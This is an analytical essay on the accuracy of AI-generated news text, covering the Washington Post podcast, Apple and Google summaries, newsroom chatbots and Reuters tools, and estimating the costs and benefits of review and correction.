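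The Post used two of the usual controls. Bailey Kattleman, its head of product and design, told Chappell that everything in the podcast was based on the paper's own journalism. One model turned a story into a short script, and a second model checked the script for accuracy before the AI voices read it.

The Post's testers failed between 68% and 84% of the scripts across three rounds of tests, according to an internal review that Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers passed or failed each script, and those from the newsroom judged whether it was publishable. The Post told testers to fail a script when in doubt, because it wanted the fullest possible list of problems.

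That instruction makes the failure rate a poor estimate of the error rate, since some rejected scripts may have been fine. But even if half the failures were false alarms or trivial, 34% to 42% of the scripts would still have had a real fault, which is far too many for a newspaper.

The meaning of the 32% pass rate in the best round also depends on what counts as one script, which Tani doesn't specify. Suppose an episode has four stories and faults in different stories are independent. If a script covers a whole episode, about 75% of the individual stories would have been acceptable (0.75^4 ≈ 0.32). If a script covers one story, only about 1% of episodes would have consisted entirely of scripts that passed (0.32^4 ≈ 0.01).

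The review also concluded that more small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. This suggests the fault was in the design. Two hosts chatting about the news need something to say to each other, and a remark about a quotation can easily turn into an opinion. The product review team recommended going ahead with the launch rather than taking the obvious options of changing the format or postponing. It promised to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and to label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors.

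Within 48 hours of the launch, Post staff had found mispronounced names, misattributed and invented quotations, and passages that presented a source's words as the paper's own position. *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’* (Darcy, 2025) reports that they began raising alarms in the newsroom's standards channel early on the day after the launch. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that the Post was deliberately warping its journalism, and that "if we were serious we would pull this tool immediately". The staff union objected that the paper corrects errors in its stories but was holding this technology to a lower standard.

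The company defended the podcast as a beta, or public trial version. A spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through research, design and a beta, and are launched fully only if they succeed with customers. Before the launch, Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, had described the underlying disagreement in The Rebooting Show's *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*. He said that for people in technology, "getting something slightly wrong is not the end of the world", while people in media often think it is.

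Khosla has a point about software, where a company can usually fix a bad button the next day, but an invented quotation is harder to undo because the listener may never hear the corrected version. The beta was also open to every registered user of the app. The measures of success Kattleman mentioned to Digiday were how often listeners returned and how much they engaged, but a listener could return every morning without learning that a quotation was false.

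The Post kept the product. It was still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts in May 2026, according to the description of an interview with Khosla, *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (Me, Myself, and AI, 2026). *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026) described the product as available in June, though the article may only repeat the launch announcement. The Post had meanwhile cancelled its flagship human-made podcast and reportedly cut nearly all of its audio staff, according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. The paper doesn't seem to have published any error rate since the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the scripts improved.

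The Post might have been able to keep an editor involved by reviewing individual stories. If 60 stories are eligible on a given day, an editor could approve one script for each in about four hours, and the software could then personalise the selection and order. Nobody could review every combination, because there are 487,635 ways to choose four stories from 60. Offering five styles of host would raise the work to 20 hours. The hosts couldn't improvise between stories and the product would be duller, but an editor would have read nearly all of it.

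### Tests that can stop a launch

The Post found the problems in testing but launched anyway. A publisher is less likely to do this if it sets a limit before anyone sees the results, such as one serious error in 100 scripts, and gives someone outside the product team the authority to enforce it. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 scripts without a serious error. A single pass-or-fail grade like the Post's isn't enough to measure this rate, because it combines serious errors with doubts.

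The test should cover the complete product, including any checker and, for a podcast, the audio, because a mispronounced name looks correct in a script. Test requests should include complicated news stories and attempts to provoke a bad answer, since some users will try this after the launch. A new model or prompt requires another test.

The next step is a small release. If a tenth of the texts have faults, 1,000 readers will reveal the common ones about as well as 100,000 would, and far fewer people will see the faulty texts. The publisher also needs to decide beforehand who can switch the product off, what finding would lead them to do it, and what readers will see in its place. Otherwise the publisher will probably decide whether to switch it off during an argument about a particular error, when the people who built the product have a strong reason to call that error an exception.

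### Apple's notification summaries

Apple took more than six weeks to switch off a faulty news feature for most of its users. The feature condensed several notifications from the same app into a line or two on the phone's locked screen. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The same summary covered two other stories accurately.

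The BBC complained to Apple on 13 December. In early January, before Luke Littler had played in the final of the world darts championship, another summary stated that he had won the title. Apple first promised to make it clearer when text was an AI summary. On 16 January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, but only in a test version of its phone software. The general release followed on 27 January. A company that controls such a feature from its own servers could suspend it in minutes.

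Apple brought the news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users now choose whether to turn them on for news and entertainment apps, and Apple warns them that summarising may change a headline's meaning and that they should verify the information. The choice and the warning make readers less likely to mistake a summary for the publisher's wording, but they don't make the summaries more accurate. Apple doesn't seem to have published an error rate from before or after the suspension.

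The BBC could not have prevented the Mangione error, because Apple controlled the model, the tests and the ability to turn the feature off. Yet the summary appeared under the BBC's name. The feature also offered little benefit to justify that risk, since a news alert is already a short summary that an editor has approved. Showing the latest alert unchanged, with a count of the others, would save almost as much space.

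### Google's AI Overviews

Google had to restrict its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search results, within weeks of their American launch in May 2024. One answer recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to hold the cheese, a suggestion that came from an old joke on Reddit. Another, based on an article from the satirical site The Onion, advised eating a small rock every day. Both answers matched their sources, so a checker that only compared answers with sources would probably have passed them.

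Liz Reid, Google's head of search, described the new limits in a blog post at the end of that month. Google used less satire and humour, and fewer posts by ordinary users where these could give misleading advice. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, such as how many rocks to eat, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped. It tightened the rules for health questions, and said it already aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly.

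The best recent accuracy figures for Google's AI Overviews come from a test that the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi searched Google for 4,326 short factual questions. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. In the February round, more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, so readers could not have confirmed those answers by following the links.

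Google objected that the questions, from an OpenAI benchmark called SimpleQA, contained errors and did not resemble real searches. The second objection is serious because the benchmark's makers chose questions that models found hard, so the error rate on everyday searches may be well below 9%. But real questions can also be harder, since many need an explanation or have an answer that depends on the date, while each SimpleQA question has one short answer that doesn't change.

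Health searches are a better test of whether excluding topics works. In a 2025 audit, Hu, Baumann and colleagues collected the results of 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview appeared on the same page as a featured snippet (a passage Google copies from one website), the two were inconsistent 33% of the time. Only 11% of the overviews contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. A parent who saw an inconsistent pair would have had to choose between them, though we can't tell from the inconsistency alone which one was wrong.

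In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age or sex. Google removed the overviews for the searches the newspaper had named, but slightly different wordings still produced them. A list of blocked searches will always have such gaps. Excluding all searches about test results would be more reliable, but it would also remove many correct answers.

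Errors in these answers reach many people. Pew Research Center's *Google announces major changes to search* cites an August 2025 survey in which 65% of American adults said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results. Google has since begun sending some searches to an interactive page where users can ask the AI follow-up questions. Nobody has reviewed the answers to these questions either, and they may cover subjects that the first question didn't mention.

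### Answers from a publisher's own archive

A publisher can keep a chatbot from using joke posts on Reddit as sources by limiting it to the publisher's own articles. Hej Aftonbladet, the chatbot of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, searches three years of the paper's journalism and gives the relevant passages to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes the answer. After nine months and 7 million questions, deputy publisher Martin Schori reported virtually no hallucinations, according to Ulrike Langer, who writes a newsletter on AI in the media.

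Langer's account doesn't explain how Aftonbladet measured this, define a hallucination or give a sample size, so the claim is best treated as an executive's impression. If one answer in 1,000 were false, 7 million questions would have produced 7,000 false answers. If readers reported one in 200 of those, the newspaper would have received 35 complaints in nine months, or about one a week. Schori could reasonably have described that as virtually none.

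The real error rate may still be low. Aftonbladet offers some pre-written questions, whose answers an editor can check in advance, and readers have to log in to ask their own. The more readers use the pre-written questions, the fewer answers depend entirely on the model. But Schori also told Langer that the chatbot launched without clear performance targets, and that a reorganisation later left it without dedicated developers for months. A chatbot that relies on an old archive can give outdated answers even if its software doesn't change, so somebody has to keep testing it.

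The Washington Post's podcast also used only the publisher's own journalism, and most of its scripts failed testing. A chatbot that answers in a few sentences has fewer chances to make errors than two hosts in conversation, which may explain part of the difference. The other likely explanation is that the Post had people looking for errors, with instructions to fail anything doubtful, while Aftonbladet has described no such test.

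The New York Times has been more cautious in releasing its first AI text for readers that no journalist has edited. In August, Semafor's Tani (2026) reported in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* that a small share of visitors were seeing a new search page with excerpts, links and short AI summaries. The summaries draw only on Times journalism. Tani still saw a risk that somebody would spend all day trying to make the tool produce something stupid.

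The Times's editorial union says the test breaks the paper's own AI standards. It wants a contract that requires human oversight of AI, a requirement that would make the search tool impractical. Jim Luttrell, who chairs the union's unit at the Times, said that AI summaries "have made embarrassing mistakes" every time anyone has deployed them. His statement is too sweeping to serve as evidence about this tool, but the Times has released nothing to rebut it. The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* notes that the paper had not disclosed which model it uses, how many readers see the summaries, whether they are labeled, or what happens when one is wrong.

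Search summaries based only on Times journalism can also repeat the newspaper's mistakes. The false Pierre Poilievre quotation remained in a Times article for more than two weeks. A summary written during that time could have repeated the quotation and linked to the article as proof. The search index therefore has to be updated as soon as editors correct an article.

An archive also won't contain the answer to every question, so the system has to decline when it finds nothing. AI search tools have been poor at this. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight of them in early 2025 by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for details such as the headline and publisher. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. Newer models may decline more readily,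 and a publisher can easily check this by adding questions to its launch test whose answers aren't in the archive.

### Community Notes

The social network X publishes Community Notes without an editor's review. Volunteers write these short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note stays hidden from ordinary users until enough raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful.

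X works this out by fitting a simple model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates each viewpoint as a number from patterns of agreement, so nobody has to state their politics. A note's helpfulness score stays low if only people on one side like it, because the last term explains their high ratings. Viewpoint can't explain high ratings from both sides, so those raise the score. X normally shows a note once its score reaches 0.40.

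Since July 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes. These notes have to pass the same test as notes by people, and only people can rate them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a 2026 field study, compared 1,614 notes by one AI writer with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts. More than 42,000 raters judged the AI notes more favourably on average, and this held for raters with different political views.

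High ratings don't establish that a note is true. Raters may not open the sources, and a fluent note with a false detail could appeal to both sides. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that X had shown fewer than 10% of the 1.76 million notes submitted between January 2021 and March 2025. Notes that appeared in 2025 took about two weeks on average. AI writers could add to the backlog, because they can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them.

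A publisher can use this approach only when many people will read the same text, so it wouldn't work for a podcast made for one listener. It could work for the most common questions to a newspaper's chatbot, where the publisher could save an answer and have staff check it against the articles before reusing it. Staff would be better than readers here, since the aim is accuracy and they can open the source.

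### Whether a warning label is enough

The Post, Apple and many chatbot makers tell users to verify what they read or hear. This prevents harm only if people notice the warning, check the text and recognise the error.

Some people miss an AI label even when a researcher has told them to read it. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which 40 people were shown news articles with a label about the use of AI at the top. In later interviews, six of them (15%) said they had not noticed or read the label in at least one session. With so few participants, the true share could be between about 6% and 30%, and it is probably higher among people glancing at a phone. Three of the six had seen a one-line label and three a detailed one, so there is no sign that the longer label was easier to notice.

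After excluding those six people, the researchers found that one-line labels led participants to look at the page for longer and move their eyes around it more, particularly when the label said AI had helped with editing. Detailed labels had no such effect. The short label may have made people curious without telling them enough. However, the measurements covered the whole page, and people may look at an article for longer without checking it. Participants preferred a design that let them choose whether to open the details.

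A label can also make readers doubt accurate text. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought headlines were less accurate when they had an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false. If 98% of a publisher's summaries were correct, labelling them all would mostly make readers distrust correct summaries.

Few people check the source. When Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary. Some readers may have checked another way, and many had no reason to check, but the figure makes it unlikely that readers routinely verify the summaries. The warning in the trial with medical students, described earlier, had no effect.

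Checking doesn't catch every error either. In the experiment with science articles, people who had the full article still accepted 26% of the wrong answers. If 1% of readers check an answer and catch 74% of the errors, checking protects fewer than one reader in 100. Even if 10% checked, more than 90% of those who received a false statement would still have no reason to doubt it.

A label is still worth having, because readers should know that no editor has seen the text. It helps more if it links to the exact passage behind each statement, because readers can check a passage more easily than a list of articles. Labels and links do little for podcast listeners. The Post's advice to "verify information" appears in its app, where someone listening in the car won't see it.

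## Weighing speed against accuracy

A warning label takes almost no time or money to add, but it stops few errors. The checks that stop more errors take up staff time, delay publication or block accurate text, so a publisher has to decide which are worth using.

### One day of 200 summaries

Suppose a publisher generates 200 summaries a day and 20 of them are wrong. Its checker flags 80% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the correct ones. Its reviewer takes two minutes per summary and catches 60% of errors. These figures are illustrative, though the reviewer's catch rate is well within the range found in the studies described earlier.

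The checker flags 34 summaries, of which 16 are wrong and 18 are sound. It misses four wrong summaries among the other 166. We assume that a reviewer who reads only the flagged summaries spends three minutes on each and catches 90% of the wrong ones, because they know where to look and nearly half of what they read is wrong.

| Policy | Review time | Wrong summaries published | Sound summaries lost |
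|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| Review everything, without a checker | 400 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Withhold the flagged summaries | 0 minutes | 4 | 18 |
| Review only the flagged summaries | 102 minutes | 5.6 | 0 |
| Withhold the flagged summaries, review the rest | 332 minutes | 1.6 | 18 |
| Review everything, with extra time for flagged summaries | 434 minutes | 3.2 | 0 |

The fractions are daily averages. For example, 5.6 is the four errors that nobody reads plus 10% of the 16 flagged ones.

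Reviewing only the flagged summaries takes about seven minutes for each error stopped, compared with 33 minutes for reviewing every summary without a checker. Errors the checker misses take much longer to find. A publisher that already withholds the flagged summaries would spend 332 minutes reviewing the rest to stop another 2.4 errors, or well over two hours for each.

For a publisher that already reviews everything, the last row shows that adding the checker takes 34 more minutes of review and reduces the errors from 8 to 3.2. That seems worthwhile, but only if the reviewer reads the unflagged summaries as carefully as before, and they may well relax when a summary has no flag.

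The delay is also longer than the review time for each summary, because summaries wait in a queue. If 20 arrive together at 8 am and one person reviews each for two minutes, the last appears at 8:40, and the average wait is 21 minutes. If the reviewer reads only flagged summaries, about 17 of the 20 can appear immediately and the others within about ten minutes.

### When the checker and the reviewer miss the same errors

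The figure of 1.6 is right only if the reviewer catches 60% of the errors that the checker missed, the same share as for errors in general. The real share is probably lower, because some errors are hard for both the checker and the reviewer to catch. For example, if a summary of the Eastmere article leaves out "unless it finds a buyer", every word in the summary still matches the source.

If the reviewer catches only 30% of the four errors that the checker missed, 2.8 wrong summaries are published each day. At worst the reviewer catches none of them. This could happen even at the same overall catch rate, because the reviewer misses eight of the 20 errors, and those eight could include all four that the checker missed. The publisher would then spend 332 minutes a day on review and still publish four wrong summaries, the same number as without the reviewer.

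A reviewer who is good at noticing omissions could instead catch all four and still miss eight of the other 16. A publisher therefore can't tell from an overall catch rate how much a reviewer adds to a checker. To find out, it can fill the test drafts described earlier with real errors that the checker missed. It can also have the reviewer focus on conditions, attribution and omissions, and leave matching numbers to software.

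### Reuters, Quartz and Fortune

The news agency Reuters has a stronger reason to hurry than most publishers because it sells news to financial traders. Even a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank decision could cost those traders significant sums, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*. Reuters's Fact Genie tool scans company press releases and suggests alerts. Gupta (2025), in *From lab to newsroom*, quotes a Reuters editor as saying that the tool scans a document in under five seconds and that the first alert often goes out within six. Reuters aims to publish the key alerts within 30 seconds.

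A Reuters bureau chief explains in WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025) that a person has to approve each alert Fact Genie suggests. But if the scan takes four seconds and the alert goes out after six, the journalist has two seconds to check it, enough to read about eight words. They may have started reading the press release while the tool was scanning it, but they can't have compared the alert with the whole document. Such a quick check is reasonable because an alert usually contains a single fact, which the journalist can compare with a single line of the release.

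Reuters now uses Fact Genie for longer text as well. Its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, said in March that the tool also writes some of the first "urgents", the opening paragraphs of breaking stories (quoted in Roush, 2026). Reuters says on Talking Biz News that it can draft one in under a minute. A paragraph connects several facts, so approving one should take longer than approving an alert.

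Between 250 and 300 Reuters journalists publish around 100,000 business alerts a month, some of them fully automated. Reuters' chief technology officer writes that "a fast wrong answer is worse than a slow right one" (Ramachandran, in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*). If one alert in 1,000 were wrong, that would be 100 errors a month, but Reuters doesn't seem to have published the actual rate.

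The closest figures are for a slower product, bullet-point summaries of Reuters's own stories. In a test described by Schulz (2025) in *Iterative AI solution development and evaluation*, three editors assessed summaries of 28 stories and rated 91% of the AI summaries accurate, compared with 82% of the existing human ones, though people were better at attribution. After the team had the model extract the relevant passages and sources before writing, accuracy rose to 97% for long summaries and 100% for short ones. If that later test was about as small, the true error rate could still be around 10% even with a perfect score.

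Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi suggest that Reuters is well placed to risk publishing quickly because traders notice wrong financial news immediately, while a political error may go unnoticed for months. Financial errors do not last as long, but a quick correction doesn't reverse the trades people made before it.

Quartz, a business news site, publishes quickly with far fewer people. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that at least 52 articles, around 20,000 words in total, appeared under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026. Most of the site's articles are rewrites of other outlets' reporting, apparently with heavy use of AI.

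Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes to find each story, generate the text, check it and publish it. Checking every article for four minutes would take nearly three and a half hours, which is possible, but nothing public shows whether anyone does this. The site lists no biography or email address for the reporter, so a reader who spots a mistake can't easily report it to the person responsible.

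Nobody has published an error rate for these articles, and Hobson (2026) rightly points out in *Quartz after the obituary* that we can infer little about accuracy from volume alone. Quartz had a poor record with AI under its previous owner, G/O Media. Harrison Dupré reported in *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop* that the site warned readers its AI articles might contain errors. Futurism found factual errors in a Quartz AI article about two astronauts, which also credited an Associated Press report to an editor at a different outlet. Quartz has since changed hands, so these cases are weak evidence about its current articles.

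Fortune's main AI-assisted writer, Nick Lichtenberg, is much slower. He has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, including seven on one day in February, according to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* That is more than an hour per story on average over a working day, although one about Disney's new chief executive took only ten minutes to get online. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025.

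Lichtenberg checks the facts against the original documents and asks companies for comment, but admits that he is less thorough than a magazine fact-checker. He sometimes starts by writing a headline and has the model write a story to fit it. This seems risky, since the model may stretch the documents to support the headline, and the person checking the story already believes the headline. Talking Biz News reports that when Fortune began the project, an internal memo required human oversight at every stage before publication. Fortune doesn't seem to have published an error rate.

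A newsroom can use the time AI saves for more reporting rather than more stories. At Cleveland.com, where a specialist uses AI to turn reporters' material into articles, reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting in the field, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

### When correcting a draft takes longer than writing

These operations save time only if checking and correcting a draft is quicker than writing the text, which it often is. A Bergens Tidende reporter can check a summary of their own story in less time than it takes to write one. The BBC needs about 30 minutes to rewrite a local story in its house style by hand, so even a ten-minute check of an AI version would save about 20 minutes.

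For doctors answering patients, the time saving is much less certain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much of each draft a clinician would change, but did not measure how long editing or writing took.

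They collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies, used 144,000 of these pairs to train models, and drew their test messages from the rest. In the two main tests, models drafted replies to 300 real messages and 100 partly synthetic ones. Primary care clinicians had also replied to the same messages, with guidance on what a good reply should contain.

The measure, called edit-F1, compares each AI draft with the clinician's reply in three steps:

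1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a specially trained model looks for something in the draft that the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite. If it finds something, this counts as a match. If not, the clinician would have to add the sentence.
3. Any sentences left over in the draft count as deletions.

The score is then:

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

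Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. The clinician would have to add two sentences and delete six, so the score is 4 / (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 33% reduction in editing, if additions and deletions count equally.

However, this reduction is relative to a useless draft. If nothing in the draft matched, the clinician would delete eight sentences and write four, making 12 edits. With two matches, they make eight edits, which is a third fewer. Starting with an empty page, they would only write four sentences. With the draft, they write two fewer sentences but have to read eight, so they save time only if reading and dealing with one draft sentence takes less than a quarter as long as writing one.

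The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the elements of a good reply, scored 0.26. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the draft text matched. By the same reasoning, the drafts would save time only if dealing with a draft sentence took less than a fifth as long as writing one. Someone who reads 240 words a minute and types 40 needs a sixth of the typing time to read the sentence, which leaves very little for checking it. People also need time to think about what to write, so the drafts might still help a little.

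Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that editing 75% of a message may take more effort than writing it from scratch, and that the edited share has to be below 30% for a substantial benefit. Physicians he works with say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. These figures are impressions, and the team has left measuring how long real edits take to future work.

The score probably overstates how much editing is needed, because a clinician may accept a sentence that they wouldn't have written. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the reply scored only 0.24. Much of the expected editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than errors.

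Adapting the models to the task slightly reduced the expected editing. The most successful method trained small models to prefer replies that had been improved in specific ways, such as by adding a question about symptoms. On average, this raised their score from 0.10 to 0.14 on the real messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the others, an improvement of about a third. It also raised the share of their drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 29%, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

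Better prompts were a less reliable way to improve scores. Describing a good reply in the prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.23 to 0.26 but lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.22. Dartmouth's announcement says that adapting AI to individual physicians can reduce editing by 26%, but that figure is Gemini's total score, most of which it had before the adaptation. The researchers recommend adapting models to individual clinicians as a next step.

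Models set up for a particular workplace also did better in another small study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026). Clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and thought that drafts from two models run by the institution would need less editing than drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. This study did not measure editing time either.

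Newsrooms may see a similar problem with experienced staff. When Reuters's parent company tested a tool that wrote synopses, junior editors worked faster with it, but senior editors took longer because they analysed the AI's choices and reread the original text. The senior editors may have caught more errors, which would justify the extra time, but Gupta's article gives no figures on accuracy. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call the time staff spend checking AI a "verification tax". Publishers can reduce it by asking the model for shorter drafts and giving it examples of the finished texts their editors want.

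### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth adding when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × c × H > T + D + L

Here p is the chance that a text contains an error when it reaches the check, c is the share of those errors the check stops, and H is the harm one published error does. On the other side, T is the cost of staff time and computing, D is the loss caused by the delay, and L is the expected value of the correct text the check removes.

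The value of p depends on the checks that come before. If the reviewer in the illustrative example costs £30 an hour, and delay costs nothing, the rule gives a different result for each group of summaries:

| Summaries reviewed | Chance of an error | Errors caught | Cost per summary | Worthwhile if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without a checker | 10% | 60% | £1.00 | £17 |
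| Flagged only | 47% | 90% | £1.50 | £4 |
| Unflagged only | 2.4% | 60% | £1.00 | £69 |
| Unflagged only, if the reviewer and checker miss similar errors | 2.4% | 30% | £1.00 | £138 |

Reviewing the flagged summaries is worthwhile for almost any publisher. Reviewing the unflagged ones is worthwhile only if errors are fairly expensive. The reviewer misses some of the same errors as the checker, which doubles how much an error must cost to justify reviewing the unflagged summaries.

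Withholding summaries takes no review time, so the main drawback is losing sound ones (L). In the example, it stops 16 errors and loses 18 sound summaries, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a sound summary does good. For Reuters, the largest drawback is probably delay (D). A two-minute review might take little staff time, but it would make the alert useless to a trader.

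The following cases also use invented figures. For a sports result, suppose 5% of summaries contain an error and each error does £20 of harm. A two-minute review costs £1 and prevents 60p of harm (0.05 × 0.6 × £20), so it isn't worthwhile even before counting the delay. Comparing the score with an official results feed costs far less than a penny and should catch nearly every wrong score. It would also have shown that Luke Littler had not yet played the darts final that Apple's summary said he had won. After this check, the publisher can release the result immediately and correct any remaining mistakes.

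Suppose a health answer has a 3% chance of containing an error, and an error would cause £5,000 of harm. A ten-minute review by a clinician at £2 a minute costs £20. Even if the clinician catches only a third of errors, like the physicians in the messaging experiment, the review prevents about £50 of harm on average.

The reviewer has to know medicine, though. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. An editor comparing the draft with a reference on the drug might have found nothing wrong, so editors would catch almost none of these errors.

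Delay can also be dangerous when a question is about health. If a reply has to wait until the next day, the system should immediately show a fixed, clinician-approved message about symptoms that need urgent care. When an answer has to appear at once and nobody can review it, the publisher can withhold whatever a strict checker flags. With gpt-6-sol's error rates from the RAGTruth test, this would prevent about £141 of harm per answer, but 28% of all answers would be sound and still be withheld. Withholding would be worthwhile unless a sound answer was worth more than about £500 to the reader.

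An accusation against a named person can justify several successive checks. Suppose 1% of drafts that accuse a named person do so falsely, and each false accusation does £50,000 of harm. After a checker has caught 80% of them, a first reviewer who catches 60% of the rest prevents an average of £60 of harm per draft, at a cost of £1. A second reviewer, also costing £1, might catch only 10% of what remains, because the two reviewers tend to miss the same things, but would still prevent £4 of harm. Calling the accused person might take 20 minutes and cost £10. If the call exposes half of the remaining errors, it prevents about £18 of harm, and it may also reveal a mistake in the source that the other checks could not find.

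An hour's delay will rarely cost enough to change this result. If the publisher can't confirm the accusation, it can leave out the name or hold the story. Most of the £50,000 represents harm to the person accused, who has no say in how carefully the publisher checks. A publisher that counts only its own likely losses will therefore stop checking too soon.

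## Corrections and legal responsibility after publication

A publisher will publish some errors however carefully it checks its text. It then has to correct them and find out why they were not caught before publication, and it may also have to answer to a court, a regulator or its own staff.

### Bloomberg's corrected summaries

Bloomberg, the financial news company, puts AI-generated bullet-point summaries on many of its articles. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that the company had to correct at least three dozen of these summaries in the first three months of 2025. One corrected summary accompanied an article that accurately reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs.

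The Washington Times (2025) found more cases through a Google search. Bloomberg took down one summary for wrongly saying that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans, another for giving a start date for tariffs without attribution, and a third for an unspecified "inaccuracy".

Bloomberg replied in a statement, reproduced by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. The statement doesn't explain how Bloomberg measured this. Even if the figure is right, it implies far more faulty summaries than corrected ones. If Bloomberg generated 1,000 summaries a day, ten a day would fall short of its standards, or 800 over 80 days. The 36 corrections would cover fewer than one in 20 of those. The gap may be smaller, because some of the 800 may have had only minor faults and journalists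 could stop a summary from appearing.

As with newspapers' printed corrections, the count leaves out errors that nobody reports. It also depends on the publisher's honesty, since a publisher that quietly deletes bad summaries will appear more accurate than one that explains each removal.

### Using an error to improve the process

Suppose a newspaper has published the Eastmere summary in which engineers said the pool repairs will cost £2 million, and Tom Brannick complains that the estimate was his. The newspaper should do four things:

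1. Correct the text and every copy of it. The summary may also be in an app, a newsletter, a translation, an audio version, a partner's website and the index that a chatbot searches. If the error went out in a phone notification, the newspaper should send another, because many people who saw the first will never open the corrected page.
2. Explain what was wrong. "An earlier version of this summary wrongly attributed the estimate of repair costs to engineers" is useful to a returning reader. "We have corrected an inaccuracy" is not.
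3. Find out which check failed. This is possible only if the system has kept the draft, the version of the source it came from, the model and instructions, the checker's scores, and the reviewer's name and changes.
4. Add the source, the faulty draft and the corrected version to a fixed set of test cases, and run the whole set again whenever the model, the instructions or the checker changes.

The records from step 3 will usually point to one of a few failures:

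| What the records show | What to change |
|---|---|
| The checker flagged the claim, but the summary appeared anyway | Block publication until somebody has dealt with every flag |
| The checker passed the claim, and the reviewer approved it | Use the draft to test both the checker and the reviewers |
| The approved version was right, and a later edit introduced the error | Repeat the checks after the last edit |
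| The summary matched an article that was itself wrong | Correct the article first, then check every text based on it |

The newspaper should also check its other summaries for misattributed claims, because a model that attributed one councillor's estimate to engineers has probably made the same kind of mistake before.

One error is a poor reason to change the checker's threshold, however. Raising it to 0.85 would catch the Eastmere claim that left out the possible buyer, but it might also flag hundreds of sound claims a day. The newspaper should try the new threshold on labelled drafts first.

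The test cases will be harder than ordinary drafts because they all got past the existing checks. A checker that catches only half of them may still catch most errors in production, so the set is useful for comparing versions of a system but not for estimating its overall catch rate. Hiding some cases from the people who adjust the instructions also helps, because they might otherwise fix little beyond the test cases themselves.

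On-demand text is harder to correct because the model writes a new answer for each reader and may repeat the mistake. After a complaint, the publisher has to keep asking the model the same question in many different wordings for weeks. Two of the lawsuits against Google involve false statements that allegedly reappeared after the company knew about them.

### Defamation cases

Defamation is a false statement that damages the reputation of a person or company. In the United States, whoever sues generally also has to show that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

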